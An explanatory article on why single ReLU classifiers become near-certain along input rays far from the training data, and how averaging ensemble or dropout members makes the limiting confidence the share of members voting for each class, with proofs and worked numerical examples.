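# How confident averaged ReLU networks and dropout samples become far from the training data

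## Background: ReLU classifiers, input rays and averaged predictions

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) are among the most widely used designs. Their well-documented fault is that they put almost all the probability on a single class when an input is far from the training data, even though the data give no reason to prefer one class there. A common remedy is to average the predictions of several networks, or of several random variants of one network. How much this helps far from the data depends on what is averaged and at what point in the computation.

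A rectified linear unit computes max(0, t), so that a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. A ReLU classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases) and applies the unit to every entry of the result. Writing h₀ for the input x, layer k computes

hₖ = max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

and the last layer leaves out the max. Its output is a list of real numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, one for each of the C classes, and these raw scores are the logits. Fully connected layers are only the simplest case. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, also admit convolutional and residual layers, pooling, and the "leaky" ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of deleting them. All of these leave the logits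 piecewise affine: the input space falls into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the logits are a matrix times x plus a constant.

The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The confidence of a prediction is its largest probability, here 0.665. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so 102, 101 and 100 give the same result. Multiplying the original logits by 10, to 20, 10 and 0, raises the confidence above 0.9999. Equal logits give every class a probability of 1/C, which is the lowest possible confidence.

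Far from all training data, 1/C is also roughly the confidence one would want. A classifier with no examples near an input has no evidence for one class over another, so the natural prediction is uniform, with 0.5 for each of two classes or 0.1 for each of ten. Hein and colleagues treat low confidence in such places as a "minimal requirement" for any classifier. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) gives 1/C as the desirable limit, and *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) also calls for a uniform distribution once an input is too far from the training set. The exact value is debatable. A forecaster who knows only that nine training examples in ten belong to one class might reasonably answer 0.9 instead of 0.5, but this kind of argument does not justify 0.9999.

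Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network meets this requirement. Its logits are weighted sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, every bump vanishes, so every logit goes to zero and the softmax returns values close to 1/C. ReLU networks have no such mechanism. According to Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), larger models and larger datasets reduce the overconfidence of neural networks but do not remove its structural cause.

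### The input ray

Proving anything about behaviour "far from the data" requires a mathematical definition of the phrase. The usual choice is to fix a non-zero input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form an input ray. A ray may also start at a point x₀ other than the origin and consist of the points x₀ + αv. Any finite training set lies within some distance R of the origin, so αx is at least α‖x‖ − R away from every training point, and this bound grows without limit as α increases. Hein and colleagues proved, as their main theorem, that the confidence of a single ReLU network almost always tends to 1 along such rays. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, instead scale one feature of the input at a time to simulate covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs between training and use. Their example is a hospital whose patients come to differ from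 those in the training data.

Rays are a crude model of unfamiliar data, because few of the strange inputs that a classifier meets in practice are enlarged copies of ordinary ones. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a ray through a photograph soon leaves the set of possible photographs, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Rays also don't show how a classifier behaves on a normally lit photograph of an animal it was not trained on.

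Rays are useful because we can describe exactly how a ReLU network's logits change along them. For positive α, max(0, αt) equals α·max(0, t), and matrix multiplication preserves the scale factor in the same way. A ReLU network without biases therefore satisfies z(αx) = αz(x). For example, if its logits at x are 2, 1 and 0, then at 10x they are 20, 10 and 0. With biases, this equation no longer holds in general, but each logit still changes at a constant rate for large enough α.

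### Where the members come from

The argument for averaging is that many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and a single trained network has just one of them, picked more or less by accident. If other plausible settings give conflicting predictions for the same input, any one of those predictions deserves little trust. Each network in the average is called a member, and there are several methods for producing members.

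A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks. Combining networks is an idea from the last century, but Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the present form in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. The networks share the same design and training data, but each has its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the examples. Their probabilities are then averaged with equal weight. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used five networks by default. They found that training each network on a different resample of the data, as is standard with decision trees, made the results worse. In one experiment, they trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of letters, so no prediction could be correct. As they added networks, the ensemble's predictions for the letters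 spread out over the classes much faster than those of Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed highly confident on some letters.

Monte Carlo dropout gets its ensemble members from one network. Dropout is a training technique that prevents overfitting by setting a random selection of hidden units, called the dropout mask, to zero on every pass. At test time, one would normally switch the masking off and multiply the weights by the probability of keeping a unit, which gives a single deterministic prediction. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left the masking on, ran the same input through the network several times with fresh masks and averaged the results. They used 1,000 passes for their plots, though ten already gave a reasonable estimate. In one demonstration, they rotated an image of the digit 1 through twelve positions and recorded 100 passes at each. The predicted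 class changed from 1 to 5 to 7, and around the middle positions the probability of the same class could be close to 0 in one pass and close to 1 in another.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the weights, chosen before looking at the data. Multiplying the prior by the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the training labels, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, which measures how plausible each setting is given the data. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights finds only a peak of this distribution. Because the full posterior of a deep network is infeasible to compute, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies a much smaller substitute, the Gaussian last-layer posterior, which holds all the earlier layers fixed and puts a normal distribution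 on the weights of the final layer alone. One way to choose this distribution is the Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and uses the inverse of the training loss's curvature there as the covariance. The distribution is therefore wide in directions where the loss is flat and the data constrain the weights only weakly. None of this requires retraining the network.

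For all their differences, these methods predict by the same formula. Let θₘ be the weights of member m, z(x; θₘ) its logits at x, and πₘ its share in the average, with the shares adding up to 1. The averaged probability of class i is

pᵢ(x) = Σₘ πₘ · softmaxᵢ(z(x; θₘ)).

In a deep ensemble of M networks, every share is 1/M. Dropout has one member for every possible mask. If n units can drop out, there are 2ⁿ masks, so one samples only a few. With a Gaussian, the members form a continuum and the sum becomes an integral, which one estimates from random draws or by an analytic approximation. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) shows that replacing the posterior with equal point masses at the members' trained weights gives the ensemble formula. The paper covers regression, where the output is a number and not a class, but the replacement concerns only the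 weights, so it also applies to classification.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

The formula applies the softmax to each member first and takes the mean afterwards. This is probability averaging. One can also reverse the order, taking the mean of the logits and applying the softmax once, which is logit averaging:

qᵢ(x) = softmaxᵢ(Σₘ πₘ · z(x; θₘ)).

Probability averaging and logit averaging can give different results. Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted members. One member has logits 4 and 0, which give the first class a probability of 0.982. The other has logits 0 and 1, which give it 0.269. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.625. Averaging the logits gives 2 and 0.5, and the softmax of these is 0.818 for the first class. Under probability averaging, each member can contribute at most one half to the result, however extreme its logits. Logit averaging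 has no such limit, so the member with the larger logits has more influence on the result.

Statisticians call averaging probabilities linear pooling and averaging logits geometric (or logarithmic) pooling. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1, because the exponential of a mean is the geometric mean of the exponentials. A geometric mean is sensitive to small factors, so one member that gives a class a probability near zero can nearly eliminate that class. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers this an advantage because geometric pooling gives serious weight to experts' low probabilities.

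Which rule is better on ordinary data remains unsettled. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that under either rule, the log probability given to the true class is at least as high as the members' average log probability, but this does not show which rule is better. Logit averaging is exactly right in some situations. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes two models that each report odds of 16 to 1 when their independent evidence justifies only 4 to 1. Their combined evidence justifies 16 to 1, which is what averaging their log-odds gives. In experiments with ensembles whose members each handle one type of input, *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found logit averaging more accurate at every size from two members to eight. Both rules are in use, and a result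 about one does not automatically hold for the other.

### Does averaging remove the certainty?

On inputs of ordinary size, averaging probabilities lowers confidence. Rahaman and Thiery, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020), pooled 30 networks on each of three datasets and found the averaged predictions consistently less confident than the individual ones. This harmed calibration where the individual networks had not been overconfident. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021), trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. The mean confidence on the house numbers was 77.5% for a single network, 62.8% for a deep ensemble of five and 60.5% for a last-layer Laplace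 approximation, all well above the 10% of a uniform prediction.

Pixel values in pictures of house numbers are bounded, but inputs along a ray are not. Two compatible theorems about the unbounded case have led to different conclusions. Ulmer and Cinà prove that ensembles and sampled posteriors, like single networks, converge to a fixed level of uncertainty as a feature grows, and conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues prove, for two classes and with a standard approximation to the integral, that a Gaussian over the weights keeps the limiting confidence below 1, and conclude that it fixes overconfidence. Both theorems can hold because a fixed level of uncertainty need not mean certainty. It remains open whether an average over members that are each almost certain is also almost certain and, if not, where between 1/C and 1 its confidence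 settles.

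## Why a single ReLU network becomes certain along a ray

The limit of an averaged prediction along a ray depends on the limit of each member's prediction. For a single network, Hein and colleagues derive this limit from the geometry of linear regions, without assuming anything about how the network was trained. A ray crosses between linear regions only finitely many times and then stays in the last one, where each logit changes linearly with α. If one logit has a larger slope than all the others, its lead grows without bound and its softmax probability approaches 1.

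### Fixing the active units makes the network affine

The only step in a ReLU network that is not affine is the max. For a given input, each hidden unit is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with output zero. Let Σₖ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit of layer k and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying by Σₖ then has the same effect as applying the max, and a network with two hidden layers becomes

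z = W₃Σ₂(W₂Σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives z = Vx + a, where

V = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁ and a = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁b₁ + W₃Σ₂b₂ + b₃.

V has one row for each class and one column for each input feature, and a has one constant for each class. Extra layers only lengthen the products. For a leaky ReLU, a small positive factor replaces each zero in Σₖ.

V and a stay the same as long as the pattern of active units does, so the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. A first-layer unit switches on or off where its input crosses zero, which happens on a hyperplane (a line, if x is two-dimensional). The unit is therefore active on one side of that hyperplane, which is a half-space. Once the patterns of all earlier layers are fixed, the inputs to a later layer are also affine in x, so each unit in that layer adds one more half-space. A region of a network with N hidden units is therefore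 an intersection of N half-spaces.

Each region is therefore convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. There are finitely many regions, because N units have at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns.

### A ray ends in one outer region

By Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues, for any x there are a number α₀ and a region that contains αx for every α ≥ α₀. The proof is by contradiction. If the ray changed regions infinitely often, it would have to return to a region it had left, because there are only finitely many. But each region is convex, so a region that contains two points on the ray also contains everything between them, and the ray could not have left it. A ray therefore passes through each region at most once, and the last region it enters is its outer region.

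The lemma gives no value for α₀, but the number of kinks along a ray is limited. With one hidden layer of n units, a ray meets each unit's hyperplane at most once, so each logit has at most n kinks along it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with twelve hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. The network used 10 kinks when trained on 5 points and all 12 when trained on 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because more data put the kinks in better places. Past the last kink, the network's output is linear. The slope of x² near x = 3 is 6, so a well-fitted network continues roughly as 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36.

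### The class with the largest slope wins

In the outer region, the logit of class i at αx is

zᵢ(αx) = αsᵢ + aᵢ, with sᵢ = vᵢ·x,

where vᵢ is the i-th row of V. The number sᵢ is the slope of the class and aᵢ its intercept. Suppose that one class, k, has a larger slope than all the others. Its margin over a rival j is α(sₖ − sⱼ) + (aₖ − aⱼ). A rival with a larger intercept may be ahead for a while, but the first term grows with α and the second does not, so class k eventually overtakes it. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(zₖ) gives

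pₖ(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(−[α(sₖ − sⱼ) + aₖ − aⱼ])).

Every exponential in the sum goes to zero, so pₖ goes to 1 and the prediction becomes one-hot. This is Theorem 3.1.

The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Its conclusion holds for "almost any" x, meaning all x outside a set of zero volume. This qualification is needed because the slopes of classes i and j tie when (vᵢ − vⱼ)·x = 0. Since the two rows differ, this equation describes a hyperplane through the origin. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so there are finitely many such hyperplanes, and together they have zero volume.

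Only the differences between the logits' slopes matter, so even if every logit falls along the ray, the confidence in the class whose logit falls most slowly still approaches 1. Rejecting inputs whose confidence is below a threshold does not protect against this, because the confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. Temperature scaling does not help either, because it divides all the logits by the same constant, so the largest slope remains the largest.

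The same formula gives the speed of convergence. Let m be the smallest slope gap, sₖ − sⱼ, between the winner and any rival, and let b (without a subscript) be the smallest intercept gap, aₖ − aⱼ, which can be negative. None of the C − 1 exponentials exceeds exp(−(αm + b)). If S is their sum, then 1 − pₖ = S/(1 + S), which is at most S. Hence, for every α ≥ α₀,

1 − confidence ≤ (C − 1) exp(−(αm + b)).

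The confidence is within ε of 1 whenever α is at least α₀ and at least [ln((C − 1)/ε) − b]/m. With ten classes, m = 0.5, b = −2 and ε = 0.001, the second threshold is about 22.2. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises it by only 4.6. In general, the confidence cannot approach 1 at a faster exponential rate, because the rival class with the smallest slope gap contributes a term that shrinks like exp(−αm).

### A network small enough to work by hand

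Take a single input x, two classes A and B, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 3).

Let the logits be z_A = 2h₁ + 1 and z_B = h₁ + 3h₂. The kinks at x = 1 and x = 3 divide the input line into three regions. For the fixed input 1, the ray is x = α.

| Input x | h₁ | h₂ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.881 |
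| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.953 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 19 | 30 | 0.00002 |

Both units are active beyond x = 3, and the logits there are

z_A = 2(x − 1) + 1 = 2x − 1,

z_B = (x − 1) + 3(x − 3) = 4x − 10.

Class B has the larger slope, 4 against 2, so m = 2. Its intercept is lower by 9, so b = −9. Its margin, 2x − 9, is negative below x = 4.5 and positive above it. At x = 10 the margin is 11, and the confidence in B is below 1 by 1/(1 + e¹¹), or about 0.0000167. The bound is e⁻¹¹, which agrees to three figures. At x = 20 the confidence is below 1 by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

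In this example, confidence climbs to 0.953 for A, drops to 0.5 and then climbs towards 1 for B. If all the training inputs lay between 0 and 4, the network would classify every one of them as A, yet its confidence in B would still approach 1 further out. The theorem does not guarantee that the winning class matches the labels of the nearest training points.

### When the limit is not one-hot

One formula covers every exception. Let T be the set of classes that share the largest slope along a ray. The probabilities of all other classes go to zero, and for a class i in T,

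pᵢ → exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ∈T exp(aⱼ).

The limit is the softmax of the intercepts over the tied classes. If T has a single member, this limit is the one-hot prediction of Theorem 3.1.

A tie can occur on an isolated ray even though the rows of V differ. If two classes share the largest slope and have intercepts 1 and 0, their probabilities tend to 0.731 and 0.269. If the intercepts are equal, both probabilities tend to one half. Such a ray runs parallel to the decision boundary between the two classes, so moving along it does not change the input's distance from the boundary. These rays have no volume, but rays close to them have very small slope gaps and therefore converge very slowly. At any distance, however large, the network is still undecided in some directions. Ulmer and Cinà's plots for a network trained on two interlocking half-moons of points show a band of high uncertainty that follows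 the decision boundary outwards.

Identical rows of V matter more because they produce a tie on every ray that ends in the region. The tie doesn't prevent certainty if another class has a larger slope. On every ray where the identical rows have the largest slope, the probabilities of the two classes converge to the softmax of their intercepts. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows "hardly imaginable" in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

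A short calculation supports them. Each row of V is a row of the last weight matrix multiplied by a matrix M that is the same for all classes, so vᵢ − vⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)M, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the last-layer weights of the two classes. When M is not zero, this difference vanishes only if the last-layer weights satisfy an exact equation, which weights that vary continuously would not generally do. The remaining case is M = 0, where the difference is always zero.

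If M = 0, then V = 0, the logits equal a throughout the region, and the prediction is softmax(a) at any distance. Its confidence can be anything from 1/C to just below 1. The small network above has such a region for negative x, where both hidden units are inactive, the logits are 1 and 0, and class A has a probability of 0.731 at any distance. Adding a third unit, h₃ = max(0, −x − 2), and adding half its output to the logit of B removes the exception without changing the outputs for positive x. At x = −20 the logit of B is then 9 against 1 for A, which gives B a probability of 0.9997.

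A constant outer region is probably rare in a network with one hidden layer, because it normally requires that no unit's output grows in the direction v. A unit's output grows in that direction when its weight vector w satisfies w·v > 0. If the weights were random and symmetric about zero, each unit would have a one-half probability of not growing, and all 64 units of a modest layer would fail to grow together less than once in 10¹⁹ cases. Training changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide, but it agrees with what Rocha and colleagues saw in 15 networks that they trained on x² with the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Fourteen of them grew without bound on both sides. In the other, every input weight ended up positive, and the output returned to a constant on the left.

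### Other starting points and single features

The convexity argument never used the origin, so a ray x₀ + αv also ends in one outer region. The logits there are

V(x₀ + αv) + a = αVv + (Vx₀ + a).

The slopes are now the entries of Vv, and the intercepts are the entries of Vx₀ + a. With these substitutions, the rest of the proof still holds, including the rate.

Parallel rays have the same slopes, even if they end in different outer regions with different matrices V. As α grows, z(x₀ + αv)/α tends to the list of slopes, and this limit is the output at v of the same network with all its biases set to zero. Dividing the input of the first layer's units by α gives W₁v + (W₁x₀ + b₁)/α, and the second term vanishes as α grows. The ReLU preserves positive scale factors, so its output is also divided by α, and the same step removes the biases of each later layer. Running the network once at v without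 biases therefore gives the slopes. In the worked example, removing the biases turns both hidden units into max(0, x), and at x = 1 the logits are 2 and 4, the slopes found above.

The network therefore becomes certain of the same class along every ray in direction v, as long as the network without biases has a single largest logit at v. The ray's starting point affects how soon this happens.

Multiplying only feature d by α is a special case. It gives a ray that starts at x with feature d set to zero and runs along one axis. The slopes are x_d times the d-th column of V. Theorem 3.1 does not settle this case, because it allows exceptions on a set of zero volume and the axes have zero volume. Ulmer and Cinà therefore state the condition explicitly in their Proposition 2: the prediction becomes one-hot if V has no zero entries in the outer region and its d-th column has no duplicates.

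These conditions are stronger than necessary. Slopes of 0 and −1 still give a one-hot limit even though one of them is zero, and duplicate slopes matter only if they are the largest. The condition on zeros is usually met anyway. In one of the paper's plots, the matrix V had a zero entry at about 6.3% of the points, all in the same outer region.

If one feature in a hospital model grows without limit in the positive direction, the model eventually predicts the same class for every patient, whatever their other measurements, barring a tie. A very large negative value may lead to a different class, but that class is also the same for every patient.

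Several features can also grow together while the rest stay fixed. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) needs this version because its classifier receives a brain scan and a date. In the paper's example, a patient's records cover 2005 to 2008 and the prediction is for 2025, so the date is far outside the known range even if the scan looks ordinary. Hoffmann and Klein split the first weight matrix into a part for the scaled inputs and a part for the fixed ones. The fixed part contributes a constant, which they add to the bias. This leaves a smaller ReLU network whose inputs all grow.

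Their corollary keeps the assumption that the complete rows of V differ, which is slightly too weak. Suppose the two logits are x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂. The rows (1, 0) and (1, 5) differ, but scaling only x₁ leaves the difference between the logits at 5x₂, however large x₁ becomes. The rows must differ in the columns for the scaled features, which Ulmer and Cinà's condition guarantees for a single column.

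### What training adds

The theorem holds for any weights, trained or untrained, so it doesn't determine how close to the data the output becomes linear along a ray. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this question for a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. It works in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting where the layer is infinitely wide and the training steps are infinitely small. Counting regions doesn't work as a proof with infinitely many units, but the paper proves that the output still becomes linear along every direction v from the origin. At the point tv, the measured slope is within ε of its final value once t is of the order of 1/ε.

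Finite networks behaved similarly in the paper's experiments. Just outside the training range, a straight line fitted to the predictions along a direction explained more than 99% of their variation, and this held across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. These were regression tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. In a classifier, if the logits are linear but their slopes differ only slightly, the margin grows slowly, and the prediction may become confident only far from the data.

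Certainty far from the training data can be correct. Xu and colleagues also prove that, in the same idealised setting, a network recovers a linear target everywhere if its training data are plentiful enough and cover all directions. If the true log-odds of two classes grow linearly with some measurement, a classifier should be almost certain at extreme values of that measurement. But a ReLU network becomes certain along almost every ray, including those on which the data give no evidence about which class is more likely.

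### Radial basis function networks

That this is a property of the architecture and not of classification in general becomes clear from Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues, which puts numbers on the behaviour of radial basis function networks. The logit of class i in such a network is

zᵢ(x) = Σₗ cᵢₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

where the sum runs over the training points xₗ, the cᵢₗ are learned weights and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. No bump is then higher than exp(−γr²), so two logits can differ by at most A·exp(−γr²), where A is the largest value, over all pairs of classes i and j, of Σₗ |cᵢₗ − cⱼₗ|. The theorem states that every class probability is within ε of 1/C whenever

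r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Cε)).

For ten classes with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this requires r to be at least 2.64. For any input further than that from every training point, each class gets a probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

The guarantee holds in every direction, and it uses the actual distance to the training data. In the ReLU bound, the training data affect the result only through the weights, and α measures how far the input has moved along a ray, whether or not there are data nearby.

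The uniform limit depends on the formula for zᵢ having no constant term. If each class had its own constant, the bumps would still vanish, but the prediction would tend to the softmax of the constants. With two classes and constants ln 9 and 0, that would be 0.9 and 0.1, which is what a forecaster would predict knowing only how common each class is.

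## Averaging probabilities: confidence settles at the share of members that agree

Each member of an ensemble becomes certain of a class along almost every ray, but not necessarily the same class. Where members disagree, the averaged probability of each class tends to the share of members that become certain of it, which is below 1. If four of five networks become certain of one class and the fifth of another, the average tends to 0.8 for the first class and 0.2 for the second.

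### The theorem and its proof

Take M ReLU networks and a ray αx on which none of them has a tie for the largest slope. Member m's vote, kₘ, is the class with the largest slope in that member's outer region. The vote share of class i is the fraction of members that vote for it:

vᵢ = (number of members m with kₘ = i) / M.

As α grows, the averaged probability of every class tends to its vote share, and the confidence therefore tends to the largest vote share.

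The members have different linear regions, so they enter their outer regions at different points on the ray. Let αₘ be the point where member m does so. There are finitely many members, so these thresholds have a largest value, and every member is affine beyond it. The single-network limit then applies to each member, so member m's probability for kₘ tends to 1 and its other probabilities tend to 0. The averaged probability of class i is the sum of the M members' probabilities for i, each divided by M. Because the sum is finite, its limit is the sum of the limits of its terms, which is 1/M for each member with kₘ = i, or vᵢ in total. The confidence is the maximum of the C averaged probabilities, all of which converge, so it tends to the largest of their limits, maxᵢ vᵢ.

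The proof works for any finite set of ReLU networks, whether they come from separate training runs, posterior samples, or dropout masks held fixed along the ray. It also works for rays that don't start at the origin.

If the members have unequal weights πₘ that add up to 1, the vote share becomes the total weight behind a class,

vᵢ = Σ πₘ, summed over the members with kₘ = i,

and the rest of the proof stays the same. Eschenhagen and colleagues considered one principled choice of weights, the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the training labels once one averages over its possible weight settings. Their members differed only in their random starting weights, so the marginal likelihoods barely varied, and they weighted all members equally in their experiments.

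When several classes tie for a member's largest slope, its probabilities for those classes tend to the softmax of their intercepts, so it splits its vote in those proportions. For example, if four of five equally weighted members vote for A and the fifth tends to 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B, the averaged probability of A tends to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.731, or about 0.946.

A weighted average of probabilities equals 1 only if every probability with a positive weight equals 1. The averaged confidence therefore approaches 1 along a ray only if every member with a positive weight gives the same class a probability that approaches 1. If a member of weight π gives a class a probability that approaches 0, the limit of the averaged probability for that class is at most 1 − π.

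*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as having "far-away arbitrarily high confidence" if the probability of some class tends to 1 along at least one ray. An ensemble avoids this fault only if its members disagree in every direction. An ensemble that becomes certain in one direction out of a thousand has the fault, just as a single network does. Vote shares allow a finer comparison because they give the limit for each direction separately.

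### Five members and one dissenter

Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and five equally weighted members with zero intercepts. Four members have slopes (2, 1, 0), and the fifth has slopes (0, 7, 1). The first four predict A and the fifth predicts B, so the vote shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

At α = 1, each of the four has logits 2, 1 and 0 and gives A a probability of 0.665. The fifth has logits 0, 7 and 1 and gives A a probability of 0.0009. The average probability of A is 0.8 × 0.665 + 0.2 × 0.0009, or about 0.53.

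| α | Averaged probability of A | Averaged probability of B | Averaged probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.395 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.294 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.795 | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| limit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

From α = 10 on, the averaged probability of A is 0.80 to more than three decimal places, because four of the five members each assign A a probability above 0.9999 and the fifth assigns almost all of its probability to B.

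The dissenter's largest slope is 7, more than three times that of the other members, and at α = 1 the dissenter already gives B a probability of 0.997. The steep slope brings the dissenter's contribution to B close to 0.2 sooner. B's averaged probability would still end at 0.2 if the slope were 700, because no member can contribute more than its weight to the average.

### The share is a limit and not a ceiling

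In the five-member example, confidence rises towards 0.8 without passing it. In other cases it exceeds the largest share and comes down to it from above. To find out which happens, split the averaged probability of the winning class k into three parts:

pₖ(α) = vₖ − S(α) + L(α).

The shortfall S is the weighted probability that members voting for k still assign to other classes. The leftover L is the weighted probability that the remaining members still assign to k. Both go to zero, and the slower one determines whether pₖ approaches its limit from above or below. In the five-member example, S shrinks like 0.8·exp(−α) and L like 0.2·exp(−7α), so S shrinks more slowly and pₖ approaches from below.

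An example with two equal members and two classes shows confidence approaching its limit from above. The first member has slopes (4, 0) and the second has (0, 1), again with zero intercepts. At α = 1 this is the pair from the earlier comparison of the two averaging rules, where the averaged probability for the first class was 0.625. The members disagree, so both vote shares are 0.5. The confidence starts at 0.5 when α is zero, peaks at about 0.637 near α = 0.7, then falls to 0.559 at α = 2 and 0.503 at α = 5. The remaining excess over 0.5 comes from the second member, whose probability for the first class falls slowly because its slope is small. An evenly split two-class ensemble can approach its limit only from above, since its confidence is never less than 0.5.

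Intercepts can make the excess much larger. Suppose five members classify inputs into A and B. Four have a margin of 2α in favour of A, and the fifth has a margin of 20 − α. The fifth member favours A until α = 20, but its vote counts for B because its margin is negative after that.

| α | Fifth member's probability of A | Averaged probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99999 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
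| 30 | 0.00005 | 0.80001 |

At α = 10 this ensemble is about as confident as any single network, even though its confidence tends to 0.8 as α grows. A member's vote is the class it predicts in its outer region, and it can predict a different class for a long way before the input reaches that region. The theorem alone therefore gives no upper bound on the confidence at any particular distance.

### Which values the limit can take

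With M equal members, the number of votes for each class is a whole number, so the limiting confidence is always a multiple of 1/M. It also has a floor. The M votes go to C classes, so at least one class receives M/C votes or more, and since votes are whole, it receives at least M/C rounded up. The lowest possible limit is therefore

⌈M/C⌉ / M,

where the half-brackets stand for rounding up. Every multiple of 1/M from this value to 1 can occur. If one class has n votes and n is at least M/C, there is always room to spread the other M − n votes over the remaining classes without giving any of them more than n.

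| Members | 2 classes | 3 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.545 | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 |

With five members and ten classes, the averaged confidence cannot fall below 0.2, which it reaches when all five members predict different classes. With two classes it cannot fall below 0.6, because the closest possible split is three to two. Adding a member can raise this minimum, because ten members can each predict a different one of ten classes, but an eleventh must predict the same class as another member.

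*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) describes the uniform value 1/C as the ideal confidence far from the data. An equally weighted ensemble can reach it only if M is a multiple of C, so it needs at least as many members as classes. Eschenhagen and colleagues used three networks for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Along a ray without ties, the averaged confidence of three such networks tends to 1/3, 2/3 or 1, while the ideal is 0.001. The gap between 1/3 and 0.001 makes no difference to someone who rejects every prediction with a confidence below 0.5.

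Unequal weights change the possible values of the limiting confidence. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and two classes, the largest share can be 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 or 1. The limiting confidence is never lower than the largest weight, so an ensemble that gives one member a weight of 0.9 has a limiting confidence of at least 90%.

The floor is a best case, and even independent members would often end up above it. If five members each picked one of ten classes uniformly at random, all five votes would differ only about 30% of the time. The largest share would be 0.4 in 61% of cases, and the limiting confidence would average 0.36. Real members share the same training data and design, so they are likely to agree more often than this.

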